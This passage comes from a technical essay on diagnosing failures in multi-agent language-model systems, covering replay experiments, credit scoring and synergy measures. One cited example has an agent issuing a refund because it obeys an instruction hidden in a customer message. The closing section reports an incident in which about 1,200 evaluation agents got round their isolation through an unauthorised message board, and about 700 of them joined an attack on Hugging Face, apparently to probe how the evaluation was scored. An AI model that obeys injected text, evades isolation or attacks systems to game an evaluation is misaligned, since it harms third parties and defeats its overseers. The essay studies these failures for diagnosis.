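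Experts who blame different agents may still agree about what caused the failure. The main example from In and colleagues is a task that agents could approach by searching the web or by writing code. One analyst expects a search first and faults the agent that started with code. Another accepts starting with code and looks for the fault elsewhere. Both might agree that either a search or better code would have given the right answer. They would then disagree only about what the agents should have done, and so about which cause counts as a mistake.

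The refund has the same ambiguity. If the router's job is only to make a rough guess, its note was not a mistake. Step 1 is then no longer a candidate for the earliest decisive error, which becomes step 2, although the causal facts are the same. The retailer could settle this by writing down what the router is responsible for. But a disagreement about whether a better note would have prevented the refund calls for re-running the system with a different note.

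MP-Bench has some of the information needed to tell these disagreements apart, because each expert described the ideal action. If two experts want the same plan but blame different steps, they are more likely to disagree about causes. But In and colleagues have a language model merge the experts' explanations into one summary for each step, so the summaries don't show which expert wanted which plan. Until someone separates the two kinds of disagreement, the 60% figure is weak evidence that the causes are ambiguous.

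### What better logging can and cannot cure

Attribution from a transcript can fail because the records are incomplete, because the decisive step is hard to identify, or because no single step was decisive.

Better logging can fix incomplete records, at least when one company runs all the agents. When agents from several organisations interact, each organisation may log its own agents well and still be unable to see what the others' agents received.

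Logging only partly solves the problem of identifying the decisive step. Full records raised step accuracy in TraceElephant, but most of the errors remained. Reducing them further would require better methods of reading the records, clearer rules about which agent checks what, and experiments on the system itself.

When causation is diffuse, no single step is decisive, so no log can be used to identify one. Suppose five agents pass the customer's message along, and each understates by five days how long ago the item arrived, so 47 days becomes 42, then 37, 32, 27 and finally 22. The retailer pays the refund because 22 is below the limit of 30. If any one agent had copied the number correctly, the final figure would have been 27 and the retailer would still have paid, but if any two had, it would have been 32 and the refund would have been refused.

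The log of this run can be complete, and everyone can agree on every fact in it. The rules for picking a decisive step still give different answers:

- Under Zhang and colleagues' definition, taken literally, correcting the first agent also corrects all the others, so the first agent is responsible.
- DCFA's scoring favours the second agent, because the predicted outcome changes when the second correction is added.
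- TraceElephant's definition picks the fourth agent. If nobody rechecks the original date, the refund becomes inevitable once the figure falls to 27.
- If the run simply unfolds after each correction, as Liao and colleagues propose, no step is decisive.

It would be accurate to report that any two of the five corrections would have prevented the refund. The retailer could also fix the problem without improving any agent, by sending the original delivery date with each message.

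Nobody knows how common it is for a failure to have no single responsible agent or step. Who&When can't be used to estimate this, because its annotators had to name one agent and one step for every failure. Wang and colleagues say that CHIEF remains untested on failures that build up from many small errors. Chen and colleagues report that many failures came from the design of the system, and that correcting a single step did not guarantee that a long run would succeed.

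## Re-running an agent system with one step changed

The retailer's engineers can test whether a better note from the router would have prevented the wrongful refund. They restore the system to its state just before the router wrote the note, substitute the better note and let the agents continue. One re-run proves little, because the agents' outputs are partly random and they might have refused the refund even with the original note. The engineers need many re-runs, and they have to decide what to compare them with.

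### From one log to many outcomes

Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, presents open-source software (CAR) that does this for a single agent. It represents a run as

τ = [s₀, (a₁, o₁), (a₂, o₂), …, (aₙ, oₙ), y]

where aₖ is the agent's action at step k, oₖ is the tool result it gets back, and y scores the outcome between 0 and 1. Before each action the agent is in a state sₖ, made up of the system prompt, the tool descriptions and all the messages so far.

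To test step k, CAR restores sₖ from the recording, changes one thing, and runs the agent to the end many times. In each re-run, the agent makes every later decision afresh. CAR then compares the share of bad outcomes with the original run. If 12 of 20 re-runs end in a wrongful refund, the estimated rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval from 39% to 78%.

CAR offers five interventions:

| Intervention | What changes at step k | Question it answers |
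|---|---|---|
| do_resample | The same model chooses its action again | Did the outcome depend on which action the model happened to choose? |
| do_action | The engineer dictates the action | Would a query that included the order number have prevented the refund? |
| do_observation | The tool returns a different result | Would the correct delivery date have prevented it? |
| do_context | The engineer edits the earlier messages | Did the router's note make a difference? |
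| do_policy | Another model takes over from this step | Would a different model have recovered from here? |

CAR uses the first of these to attribute failures. Redrawing an action from the same model adds no outside knowledge of what the agent should have done.

### An irrelevant step that looks responsible

Suppose an agent acknowledges a customer's message (step 1), approves or refuses the refund (step 2) and calls the payment tool (step 3). It wrongly approves 60% of requests like this one, however it words the acknowledgement, and it always pays approved refunds. In the original run, it paid the refund.

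If the engineer redraws step 3, the agent still pays every time, but if she redraws step 2, it pays 60% of the time. Redrawing step 1 also gives 60%, because the agent then has to decide about the refund again. As a result, the acknowledgement in step 1 appears to matter as much as the decision in step 2. Shah points out that this confound affects any method that redraws a step and runs the agent forward.

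CAR deals with this by looking for the point of commitment, the latest step at which redrawing still changes the outcome. It counts the outcome as changed if the confidence interval for the change excludes zero. Here, this correctly identifies step 2. The rule resembles TraceElephant's definition of the decisive step as the one where failure becomes inevitable, but CAR measures this by experiment.

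The rule can mislead, however. Suppose the agent rechecks the date just before paying in 5% of cases, and then doesn't pay. The share of re-runs that end in a wrongful refund is now:

| Redrawn from | Agent never rechecks | Agent rechecks 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 (acknowledgement) | 60% | 57% |
| Step 2 (decision) | 60% | 57% |
| Step 3 (payment) | 100% | 95% |

With 20 re-runs of step 3, the engineer would expect one rescue. A simple bootstrap interval, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the results, excludes zero only after about four rescues, so the rule will usually select step 2. With 200 re-runs, she would expect ten rescues, and the rule would select step 3 instead, just because she did more re-runs.

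The rule also tends to select a late step when correcting any one of several steps would have worked. In the five-step version of the refund, Who&When's convention selects the earliest such step, the router's note, whereas the point of commitment would be the latest, the refunds agent's approval, as long as the agent sometimes checks the date when that step is re-run.

Habitual mistakes are a bigger problem. Suppose the refunds agent omits the order number every time because the tool's description doesn't mention it. Redrawing that step never produces a complete query, so the step's measured effect is zero, even though a complete query would have prevented the refund. To find this cause, an engineer would need to write the query themselves or edit the tool description. Similarly, in Shah's main example, a support agent issues a full refund because it obeys an instruction hidden in a customer's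 message. If the hidden instruction worked every time, no redraw would change the outcome.

The confound itself has a more direct remedy, which is to compare re-runs with other re-runs instead of with the original outcome. Let bₖ be the rate of bad outcomes when the steps before k keep their actual actions and the agent redraws everything from k onwards. Then

contribution of the actual action at step k = bₖ₊₁ − bₖ

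For the last step, the original outcome replaces bₖ₊₁. In the second version of the example, the three contributions are 57 − 57 = 0, 95 − 57 = 38 and 100 − 95 = 5 percentage points. The acknowledgement contributes nothing because the agent redraws the later steps on both sides of the comparison. More re-runs make the numbers more precise but don't change how the blame is divided among the steps. *Credit Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, 2026) uses a comparison of this kind, which still can't detect a habitual mistake.

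### Two steps that fail together

CAR also estimates Shapley values for failures that happen only when more than one step goes wrong. The value of a set of steps S, written v(S), is the probability of a bad outcome when the steps in S keep their actual actions and the agent samples new actions for the other steps. The software estimates the Shapley values from a random sample of the possible orderings of the steps.

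Shah tested this on an artificial causal model with a known answer. The outcome is bad only if two particular steps both fail, and a redrawn step fails with probability q. The total to divide is 1 − q², which is 0.91, so q = 0.3. The exact Shapley value of each step is therefore

½ × (0.3 − 0.09) + ½ × (1 − 0.3) = 0.455

CAR's estimates were 0.44 and 0.45 for the two steps and about 0 for a third, irrelevant one, adding up to 0.909. The individual estimates are close to the exact values, which is better evidence for the method than the sum is, because the contributions in any order should add up to the total even if the method divides them wrongly.

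Redrawing one step at a time does worse on this model. If the two steps come one after the other, redrawing from the first lowers the probability of failure by 0.91 and redrawing from the second lowers it by 0.70, which add up to 1.61. Only the second step would count as the point of commitment, although the failure needed both.

In another artificial model with one pivotal step, CAR found that step. These tests show that the calculations work when the causal structure is simple and the outcome is easy to score. They come from a single author, and the demonstrations use simulated tools. The results don't show how often CAR would find the cause of a failure in a deployed agent.

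### Where a run could be rescued

Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalFlow*, ask a language model to repair each step instead of having the agent redraw it. The repair model sees the step, what came before it and feedback about the failure, and proposes up to three small edits. The step's score is

CRS(sᵢ) = 1 if at least one proposed edit turns failure into success, and 0 otherwise

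This finds steps where someone could have rescued the run, even if nothing went wrong at those steps. Suppose the database returns the wrong date with no indication of which item it belongs to, and the refunds agent approves the refund, which is reasonable given the information it has. A repair model that is given the fact that the refund was a mistake can change the approval to a refusal, so the step scores 1. The redrawing method has the agent decide again from the same information. The agent will approve again almost every time, so the method gives the step an effect near zero.

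CausalFlow works better for habitual mistakes, because its repair model can add an order number that the agent always omits. It suits an engineer who is deciding where to add a check and needs to know where a run can be rescued. Redrawing the step is better for finding where a particular run departed from the agent's usual behaviour. Neither method can show whether the agent did its job badly, because that depends on what the job was.

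A score of 1 also becomes more likely as the number of proposals grows. If later steps vary at random and any re-run has a 20% chance of succeeding, the probability that at least one of three edits to an irrelevant step succeeds is 1 − 0.8³ ≈ 0.49.

Bonagiri and colleagues tested CausalFlow on four benchmarks, where it repaired 555 of 1,299 failed runs (42.7%). The rate was 52.4% on school mathematics, 44.5% on medical browsing, 41.2% on programming and 21.9% on difficult web searches. The programming results contain an error, since 523 passes and 488 failures add up to 1,011, not the 947 problems listed. A simpler method that asked the model to improve its answer repaired 80.3% of its programming failures but made larger edits.

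On the mathematics problems, CausalFlow's repairs raised accuracy from 75.0% to 88.1%, the same score as a model that answered directly. CausalFlow had started lower because it makes the agent write its work in a structured format, so the repairs only recovered the accuracy lost to that format.

The results on the two browsing benchmarks need even more caution. Bonagiri and colleagues gave the repair model the correct answer as a reference, with instructions not to use it directly. Without this reference, results fell by 21 percentage points on the web searches and 6 on medical browsing. The first drop is about as large as the whole repair rate on that benchmark. The researchers also had a language model predict whether each browsing repair would succeed, rather than re-running the agent to find out. A manual check of 30 repairs per benchmark found that about 91% and 86% of these predictions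 were right.

AgenTracer, a 2025 system, also depends on knowing the right action. As Shah describes it, it replaces actions in failed multi-agent runs with correct ones, replays the runs, and trains a model to score steps. Labels made this way would also show where a correct action rescues a run, so they would not distinguish a bad decision from a reasonable one based on bad information.

### Effects that pass through other agents

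When several agents interact, an engineer may also want to know how a change at one step reached the outcome. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (Liu and Li, 2026) describes a method called C3 that fixes the history up to one agent's decision, samples alternative messages from that agent and measures how each affects the result. This gives the message's total effect but doesn't show how that effect reached the outcome.

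Stelios Triantafyllou and colleagues call the part of an action's effect that passes through particular agents an agent-specific effect. It is similar to the indirect effects that researchers measure inside a model. Suppose the router could have marked the ticket "check date". To measure the effect of that change through the refunds agent, an investigator keeps the router's original action but has the refunds agent do what it would have done if the ticket had been marked, while every other agent does what it actually did. To measure the effect through the environment, the investigator changes the router's action and holds all the later agents to their actual actions.

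Suppose 80 of 100 similar tickets end in a wrongful refund. The mark would lead the refunds agent to stop 30 of them and the payments agent to stop 10, and would make the payment software hold 20 whatever the agents did. These add up to 60, but the mark might prevent only 50 refunds in total, because some tickets would be stopped twice. As with other joint effects, the engineers could divide the overlap using Shapley values or report it separately.

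These calculations assume that we know what each agent would have done in the same run with a different input. We can't learn this from re-runs, which give only rates, and rates couldn't explain an individual refund in the retailer's prompt trial either. A claim about one particular run has to hold fixed the chance events in that run.

For example, suppose the refunds agent approves 60% of such requests after the original note and 30% after a better one. In the actual run, it approved. The software draws a random number u between 0 and 1 and approves after the original note if u is below 0.6. If it approves after the better note when u is below 0.3, half of the requests it approved after the original note would still have been approved after the better one. If it instead approves after the better note when u is above 0.7, none of them would have been. Both rules give the same approval rates,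 so we could not distinguish them by re-running the system, however many times we did it.

An engineer could choose one version by assuming, for instance, that a better note never turns a refusal into an approval. Another way to hold chance fixed would be to use the same random numbers in both runs, but Shah notes that this is hard with language models. Once the two runs differ by a word, the same random number selects from a different set of next words.

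### Checking credit scores against replay

Researchers can also use replay to test less compute-intensive ways of scoring steps. Developers increasingly train agents by rewarding individual steps as well as the final outcome, so they need a score for each step. Zhang tested whether common scores match the effects measured by replay.

A judge model produces one score by rating each step 1, 0 or −1. Another score, implicit credit, measures the probability that the agent's own model assigns to an action when the prompt also states how the run ended, relative to the other steps in the run. Zhang also tested the model's plain confidence in its action.

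The agent was Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, working through 50 household tasks in a text simulation called ALFWorld. At each step, Zhang re-ran the actual action and tried four alternatives produced by the model, running each at least three times. The step's effect was the average success after the actual action minus the average after the alternatives.

The first version of the paper, from August 2026, concluded that none of the scores was reliably better than a shuffled copy of itself. Within a run, the typical rank correlation with the replayed effects was 0.02 for implicit credit and 0.11 for the judge. Implicit credit correlated at 0.75 with the probability the model had given the action, so it mostly reflected the model's confidence. In one run, the agent tried to take the same cloth from the same place four times in a row, although the first attempt had done nothing. The scorer gave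 the repeated attempts a confidence above 0.9999.

In a later version, Zhang is more favourable to the judge and more cautious about replay. Under a different statistical test, the judge's weak correlation was unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0024), though the judge may just be responding to the type of action or the stage of the run. Zhang also tested whether replay gives consistent results by measuring the effects of 172 steps from 43 of the runs twice, using 16 new re-runs per action each time. The rank correlation between the two sets of measurements was only 0.33. Among 150 pairs of steps from the same run whose effects differed in both sets, the sets agreed on which effect was larger in 103. In the second set, only three of the 172 effects were clearly different from zero.

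Even perfectly accurate scores would correlate poorly with measurements this noisy, so the low correlations in the first version are weak evidence against the scores. The original design was even noisier. If an action fails in all three of its re-runs, its true success rate could still be as high as 63% at 95% confidence, since 1 − 0.05^(1/3) = 0.63.

Zhang also tried using the scores to rescue 30 failed runs. For each run, the software chose the lowest-scoring of four steps, re-ran four alternative actions 16 times each and kept the most successful one. In fresh re-runs, the chosen alternatives succeeded 10.2% of the time when implicit credit selected the step, compared with 1.7% for the original actions at the same steps. But the same procedure succeeded 6.9% of the time at a randomly chosen step, and implicit credit's advantage over random choice could easily be chance. Much of the benefit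 therefore seems to come from trying alternatives, whichever step is chosen. CausalFlow's repair rates also need to be compared with those from randomly chosen steps.

Even the benefit of choosing among alternatives is uncertain. At the steps that implicit credit selected, picking the alternative with the best re-runs beat using the model's first alternative by 7.5 percentage points. When Zhang repeated the experiment with nearly every step eligible for selection, the advantage was 0.8 points (interval −1.3 to 3.8).

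In a separate experiment, Zhang trained agents with the different scores. None reliably beat the untrained model, but the experiment could detect only differences of about 12 points or more. All this evidence comes from one simulated environment and models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. It also doesn't cover methods that calculate credit from the rewards of runs that pass through identical states.

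### What a replay cannot restore

Even when the messages before step k are restored, the model may behave differently than it did in the original run. According to Shah, hosted models can give different answers even at temperature 0, the setting that is supposed to remove randomness. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the result, and that order may depend on how many other requests the server is processing. CAR therefore reports how often a replayed step reproduces the recorded action. A local model that handles one request at a time with a fixed random seed can replay a run exactly.

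Small differences in the software can also affect the results. Zhang repeated part of the study with a Llama model and found an error in the template that formats messages for the model. Checks that compared files had missed the error because every copy of the files was identical. Correcting the template changed one of the study's basic rates by about 12 percentage points.

The outside world is harder to restore. Liu and Li list hidden state, irreversible operations and external services that change over time, none of which an engineer can reconstruct from a text log. The retailer can't pay $180 twenty times to find out how often its agent makes the mistake, so it needs a simulated payment tool. A simulated database is harder to build. It can repeat the recorded answer to the original query, but if the agent now includes the order number in its query, the log contains no answer. The retailer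 would need a copy of the database as it was on that day.

Re-running steps also takes a lot of compute. Testing every step of a 20-step run with 20 re-runs each takes 400 continuations, and Shapley values take more. Zhang's two sets of measurements required 27,520 continuations, 82 million tokens and 28 hours on an A100 data-centre chip. They covered 172 steps with a small model, and nearly all of the individual effects were still indistinguishable from zero.

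Reading the transcript first and replaying only the suspicious steps reduces the number of re-runs. Bonagiri and colleagues describe a debugger for multi-agent systems, DoVer, that works this way, forming hypotheses from the log and then testing them by intervening. If the reader overlooks the step that mattered, however, it won't be tested.

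## Testing whether a system does more than its parts

Re-running a ticket with one step changed tests that step but leaves the connections between the agents the same, so it can't show whether those connections produce something that no agent would produce alone. Researchers test for this either by changing how the same agents connect or by measuring whether the agents together carry information about an outcome that none of them carries separately.

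### The same agents, connected differently

The retailer's date checker can stop a payment only if it runs before the payment agent. Suppose wrongful refunds rise from 1% to 5% when the retailer swaps their order. Neither agent has changed, so the four points are an effect of the organisation:

effect of organisation = Y(members, new organisation) − Y(members, old organisation)

The effect may differ with other members, just as a scaffold's effect depended on the model.

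Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, made this kind of comparison for nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks, 260 configurations in all. Task prompts and tools stayed the same throughout. A single agent was the baseline for four kinds of team:

- Independent agents work separately, and the system joins their answers without comparing them.
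- Decentralised agents debate the task in rounds to reach a consensus.
- A centralised team has an orchestrator, an agent that hands out subtasks and checks the results.
- A hybrid team has an orchestrator and also lets the other agents message each other.

The table gives average success rates on financial analysis, PlanCraft (planning how to make items in Minecraft) and all six benchmarks. The last column is the paper's estimate of how much each arrangement amplifies errors.

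| Arrangement | Finance | PlanCraft | All six | Error amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 35% | 57% | 47% | 1.0 |
| Independent | 55% | 17% | 37% | 17.2 |
| Decentralised | 61% | 33% | 48% | 7.8 |
| Centralised | 63% | 28% | 46% | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | 60% | 35% | 45% | 5.1 |

On the finance tasks, the centralised team beat the single agent by 28 percentage points. Independent agents, which never communicate, beat it by 20. Most of the improvement came from having several agents search at once, and only the remaining eight points came from how they worked together. On PlanCraft, dividing the work hurt performance. A single agent could look up a recipe, move the ingredients and craft the item in three turns, whereas a centralised team gave one agent the recipe and another the inventory, even though every agent had instant access to both.

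The error amplification of 17.2 for independent teams estimates the extra work that coordination failures cause, based on the tokens in the agents' traces. It doesn't mean that these teams fail 17 times as often as a single agent. By the averages in the table, they fail about 1.18 times as often as a single agent, and centralised teams fail about as often as a single agent. It is unclear what the 17.2 refers to, since independent agents don't coordinate and the paper's classification of errors records no coordination failures for them.

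Kim and colleagues also tested whether error amplification predicted success in a regression that included other measures of coordination, and found no significant main effect (p = 0.658). This is weak evidence either way, because each measure has one value per architecture, and five architectures are too few to separate the effects of five measures.

The paper's token figures are also inconsistent. It says that all arrangements had the same total number of reasoning tokens, averaging 4,800 per trial. The single agent and the centralised team had nearly the same success rate, so their success per token should be nearly equal. But the paper reports 67.7 successes per 1,000 tokens for the single agent and 21.5 for the centralised team, which suggests that the team used about three times as many tokens. Extra computation could therefore explain some of the gain on the finance tasks. The comparison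 still shows that organising the same models differently can make them do much better or much worse, depending on the task.

A more direct way to measure how an arrangement spreads errors is to plant the same error in each one. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) puts a false statement in the instructions of the first agent and records what share of the agents has adopted it after each message. This separates the effect of the connections from the luck of which errors the agents happen to make. In chains, the error advanced one agent at a time. In denser networks, an agent may hear it from several others, and the paper's model treats each exposure as another chance to adopt it:

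probability of adoption = 1 − product over neighbours j of (1 − qⱼ)

where qⱼ is the chance that neighbour j's message is enough. If each message has a 30% chance, three of them have a 1 − 0.7³ = 66% chance. Real agents may be less predictable than this, because one that ignored a claim the first time may have a reason to keep ignoring it.

### A bias that lone agents did not show

In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) compared lone agents with populations of the same agents. In each round of their game, two agents each pick a name from a list and score if the names match. Each agent remembers only its own recent rounds, but the whole population settles on one name.

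If nothing favoured either of two names, each would win about half the time. When populations played 40 runs with each pair, M beat Q, X beat Y, and Alice beat Bob every time. The paper also counts F's 24 wins out of 40 against J as a collective bias, but chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about a quarter of the time.

The researchers report that strong collective biases can appear even when the individual agents seem unbiased. But when the game's list contained the whole alphabet, lone agents already preferred A, and the populations settled on A.

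A test of a lone agent can miss a bias that depends on the agent's memory of earlier rounds. The researchers measured individual bias in agents with no such memory. Suppose an agent picks Q and M equally often when its memory is empty, but picks M 55% of the time after a failed match. Their test would find no bias, yet a population of these agents would drift towards M if many early matches failed. The bias would then come from how each agent responds to its history, and the population would supply the histories. An investigator could check for this bias by giving a lone agent an invented record of past rounds. If the bias appeared, the group would have caused it only in the sense of creating the conditions for it.

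### Information that only the parts together carry

The second test doesn't require changing the system. In *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, Riedl and Rosas (2026) propose that a system counts as emergent only if its parts carry synergistic information about a relevant outcome, meaning information available only from the parts together.

XOR, the function from the small networks, is the standard example. Let X₁ and X₂ be independent fair coin flips, each recorded as 0 or 1, and let Y be 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Mutual information, written I(X; Y), is the number of bits by which knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y. Knowing X₁ alone leaves Y equally likely to be 0 or 1, so I(X₁; Y) = 0, and the same is true of X₂. Knowing both determines Y, so I(X₁, X₂; Y) = 1 bit, and all of it is synergy.

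Partial information decomposition extends this to cases where the parts also carry information separately. It divides the information into a redundant part (Red), which either source supplies, a unique part for each source (Un₁ and Un₂), and a synergistic part (Syn):

I(X₁; Y) = Red + Un₁
I(X₂; Y) = Red + Un₂
I(X₁, X₂; Y) = Red + Un₁ + Un₂ + Syn

The three quantities on the left come from the data, but there are four unknowns on the right. In XOR, the first two quantities are zero, so Red, Un₁ and Un₂ must also be zero. Usually the equations have many solutions, so researchers have to define one of the unknowns, most often redundancy.

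Take the prompt line and the wrong date, and suppose that each is present on half the tickets, independently, and that a wrongful refund needs both. Each fault alone then carries 0.311 bits about the refund, and together they carry 0.811. Subtracting the first two equations from the third gives

Syn = 0.811 − 0.311 − 0.311 + Red = 0.189 + Red

Redundancy can range from 0 to 0.311, so synergy can range from 0.189 to 0.5. A common rule, minimum mutual information, sets redundancy equal to the smaller of I(X₁; Y) and I(X₂; Y), which gives a synergy of 0.5. It therefore treats the two faults as carrying the same information, although they occur independently. Another measure that Riedl and Rosas work through for the same case gives a synergy of 0.311. They say no definition is best for every purpose, and some of the properties researchers want in a definition are incompatible.

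The decomposition gives the same numbers whether the refund requires both faults or either one is enough. Swapping the labels 0 and 1 turns one case into the other, and mutual information doesn't depend on labels. The engineer therefore can't use the decomposition, or the Shapley value, to determine whether she has to repair one fault or both.

With more parts, the number of terms grows so fast that a full decomposition becomes impractical at about six. Riedl and Rosas describe a simpler score for larger systems. Let V be a signal that describes the whole group, such as its total error, and let X₁ to Xₙ be the states of the n parts. Then

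Ψ = I(V now; V later) − sum over k of I(Xₖ now; V later)

A positive score means that the group signal predicts its own future better than the parts' separate predictions add up to.

The score subtracts redundant information once for every part that holds it. Suppose ten agents all hold the same bit, and each also holds a random bit of its own. The group signal has two bits: the shared bit, and a second bit that records whether an odd number of the private bits are 1. Neither of these two bits changes before the next round, so the signal predicts 2 bits of its own future. Each agent predicts the shared bit but nothing about the second bit, so the score is 2 − 10 = −8, even though the second bit is pure synergy. Riedl and Rosas therefore treat a negative score as inconclusive.

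A positive score can also mislead, because it doesn't require the agents to influence each other. Suppose two agents never interact. Over many runs, each agent picks 0 or 1 at random at the start of a run and repeats it until the end, and the group signal is their total. The total carries 1.5 bits about its next value, and each agent's choice carries 0.5 bits about that value, so Ψ = 1.5 − 1 = 0.5. The score is positive because the signal adds the two choices together.

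### Ten agents guessing a number

Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, applied these measures to groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents. Each agent guesses a whole number from 0 to 50, and the ten numbers have to add up to a hidden target. The agents don't see each other's guesses or know the size of the group. After each round they learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

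Identical agents can get stuck when their guesses have to add up to a target. If the target is 83 and all ten agents guess 8, the total is 80, and if they all move to 9, it is 90. They can reach 83 only by behaving differently from one another, for example with seven guessing 8 and three guessing 9.

Riedl ran 200 groups in each of three conditions. In the plain condition, the agents received only the rules and advice to search by halving the range. In the persona condition, each agent also received a persona, such as a Serbian quantum engineer who likes classical music. In the third condition, each agent received a persona and an instruction to consider what the others might guess. Riedl calls this the theory-of-mind condition, after the psychological term for reasoning about other minds.

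The practical score was significant in only about 3.5% of individual groups, fewer than the 5% expected by chance, so the case for emergence depends on pooling the groups. After correction for bias, the typical score was above zero in all three conditions, most clearly in the plain one. A second test, of synergy between pairs of agents, was significant in 37% of plain groups, 44% of persona groups and 18% of theory-of-mind groups.

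How much of this reflects coordination depends on the baseline. Riedl repeated the pairwise test in two versions, both with the guesses sorted into three levels instead of two. One version removed steady trends over time from the data. The other removed the behaviour expected from a group of simple programs that each used binary search and ignored the others. The table gives the p-values for synergy above zero.

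| Condition | Steady trends removed | Independent searching removed |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.0004 | 0.999 |
| Persona | 0.000003 | 0.896 |
| Theory of mind | 0.991 | 0.025 |

The two baselines lead to opposite conclusions. Riedl considers the second stricter and more relevant, which seems right, because the question is whether the agents do more than search separately. By that baseline, only the theory-of-mind groups pass, and only narrowly. Riedl also describes the minimum rule for redundancy as a conservative check, since it tends to overstate redundancy. But in the equations above, overstating redundancy raises synergy by the same amount.

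Other results support a real difference in the theory-of-mind groups. Their agents settled into more distinct roles, and the combined guesses of three agents predicted the group's next error, unlike in the other conditions. However, three agents' guesses predicted it no better than those of the best pair among them, so there was no sign of structure that needed all three. Success rates did not differ significantly between the conditions. Within groups, neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted success, but a combination of the two did (p = 0.014). Riedl interprets this as a need for both different roles and a common aim.

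Riedl assigned the conditions at random, so the instructions caused the differences between them. However, the instructions changed only the members, not the organisation, because all 600 groups had the same connections, feedback and rules. The experiment shows that a prompt can change how a group behaves, which is an effect of a component on a system property. To measure the effect of organisation, one would keep the prompts fixed and change the feedback, for instance by letting agents see each other's guesses.

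### Synergy between attention heads

The same method works inside a model. In *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma, Llama and Qwen models prompts ranging from grammar correction to writing a consoling dialogue, and recorded the size of each attention head's output at each of 100 generated tokens. They then estimated how much synergy and redundancy persisted over time in every pair of heads, and ranked the heads from most synergistic to most redundant.

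Heads in the middle layers were mostly synergistic, while those in the early and late layers were mostly redundant. This pattern was absent at the start of one model's training and developed gradually. As the researchers acknowledge, the size of an output is a crude summary, because two heads can produce outputs of equal size that push the answer in opposite directions.

They then found that ablating heads in order of synergy changed the model's predictions more than ablating them in random order. On a benchmark of mathematics problems, adding noise to the most synergistic quarter of the heads reduced accuracy more than adding it to randomly chosen heads, and adding it to redundant heads reduced it least. In a small model, reinforcement learning improved mathematics performance more when it updated only the most synergistic half of the heads than when it updated only a random half or the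 most redundant half. Supervised training, in which the model learns from worked examples, showed no such difference.

These experiments are good evidence that the highly ranked heads matter, but weaker evidence that they matter because of synergy. The ranking favours middle layers, whereas a random selection draws on all layers, so the damage may be due to where the heads are. A comparison with random heads from the same layers would test this. Removing a whole set of important heads would also do a lot of damage even if each head contributed independently. To measure how heads interact, one could ablate pairs of them, separately and together.

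### From synergy to causation

Recorded data can show synergy even where there is no causal effect. Suppose a hidden rule decides whether the retailer will pay a refund, then gives one agent a random bit. It gives a second agent the same bit if the refund will be refused, and the opposite bit if it will be paid. Neither bit alone predicts the refund, but the two together predict it perfectly, so there is a full bit of synergy, as in XOR. Changing either bit would not affect the refund, because the rule made the decision before it gave out the bits.

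Riedl and Rosas distinguish observational synergy from interventional synergy, and recommend randomising a prompt, a connection or a component before making causal claims. In this example, an engineer who set the two bits at random would find that the refunds didn't depend on them and that the interaction between the bits was zero.

Copies of one model make the inference harder still, because they share weights and often much of their context. Suppose two copies read the same task description. Half of the descriptions contain a phrase that makes each copy break a rule 90% of the time, and without it each does so 10% of the time. If one copy breaks the rule, the chance that the other does too is

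(0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1) / 0.5 = 0.82

Overall, each copy breaks the rule half the time. The copies appear to influence each other, but forcing one to break the rule would leave the other's rate at 50%. The description they share confounds the comparison, as customers' disputes did for the policy handbook.

Measures of synergy can also miss influence between agents. Riedl and Rosas point out that perfectly synchronised or cloned parts can supply only redundant information. If one agent persuades a hundred others to make the same choice it did, the measure records redundancy, even though the persuasion may have been decisive.

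### About 1,200 agents and a message board

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published in August 2026 by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 agents that should have had no contact with each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. According to METR, they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

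At least two explanations fit these counts. About 58% of the agents might have attacked without any contact, because the model was disposed to attack in that situation. Or only one agent in a thousand might have started an attack alone, with the others joining after they read about it. Even then, the chance that at least one of 1,200 agents would start an attack is 1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰, or about 70%.

The messages are strong evidence that the agents worked together. They are weaker evidence of why each agent took part, because an agent that would have attacked anyway could also use the board to share its work. The agents also shared a reason to attack, since they were all under the same kind of evaluation. Showing that agents joined after reading the board wouldn't prove that the board led them to join, because agents already looking for a way round the evaluation may have been the most likely to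 read it.

The incident does establish a conditional disposition, since more than half of the agents took part in that situation, with that board available. The interaction account also depends on this disposition, because messages can recruit only agents that are ready to join. It is still unknown how many would have attacked without the messages.

A comparison run could answer it, using the same model, tasks and tools in a sealed simulation and changing only the communication. The two accounts predict different results:

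| Condition | If the attack came mainly from individual dispositions | If it spread mainly through interaction |
|---|---|---|
| No contact between agents | Many attack separately | Few attack |
| Working message board | Many attack in every group | Many attack in some groups, few in others |
| Board with proposals to attack filtered out | Many attack | Few attack |

The first two conditions are both essential. The third tests whether the proposals themselves matter or whether any useful exchange of information would have the same effect.

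Each run of a connected group counts as one observation of the board's effect, however many agents the group contains, because the agents' choices depend on each other. Groups of 50 would take less computation, but if one agent in a thousand starts an attack, only about 5% of such groups would contain a starter, and the board would look almost harmless. The researchers could instead plant a proposal in every group, as in *From Spark to Fire*, and measure how far it spreads. Separate runs of lone agents would show how often an agent starts an attack by itself.

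The no-contact condition would also have to block every other channel. The agents in July were already supposed to be isolated, so their use of the board was part of the behaviour to explain. If agents in the simulation found another way to communicate, the comparison would fail, but the failure would show that they tend to get round isolation. Repeating all three conditions with a second model would show whether that tendency, or the readiness to join an attack, is specific to the first model.

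## When component properties fix system properties

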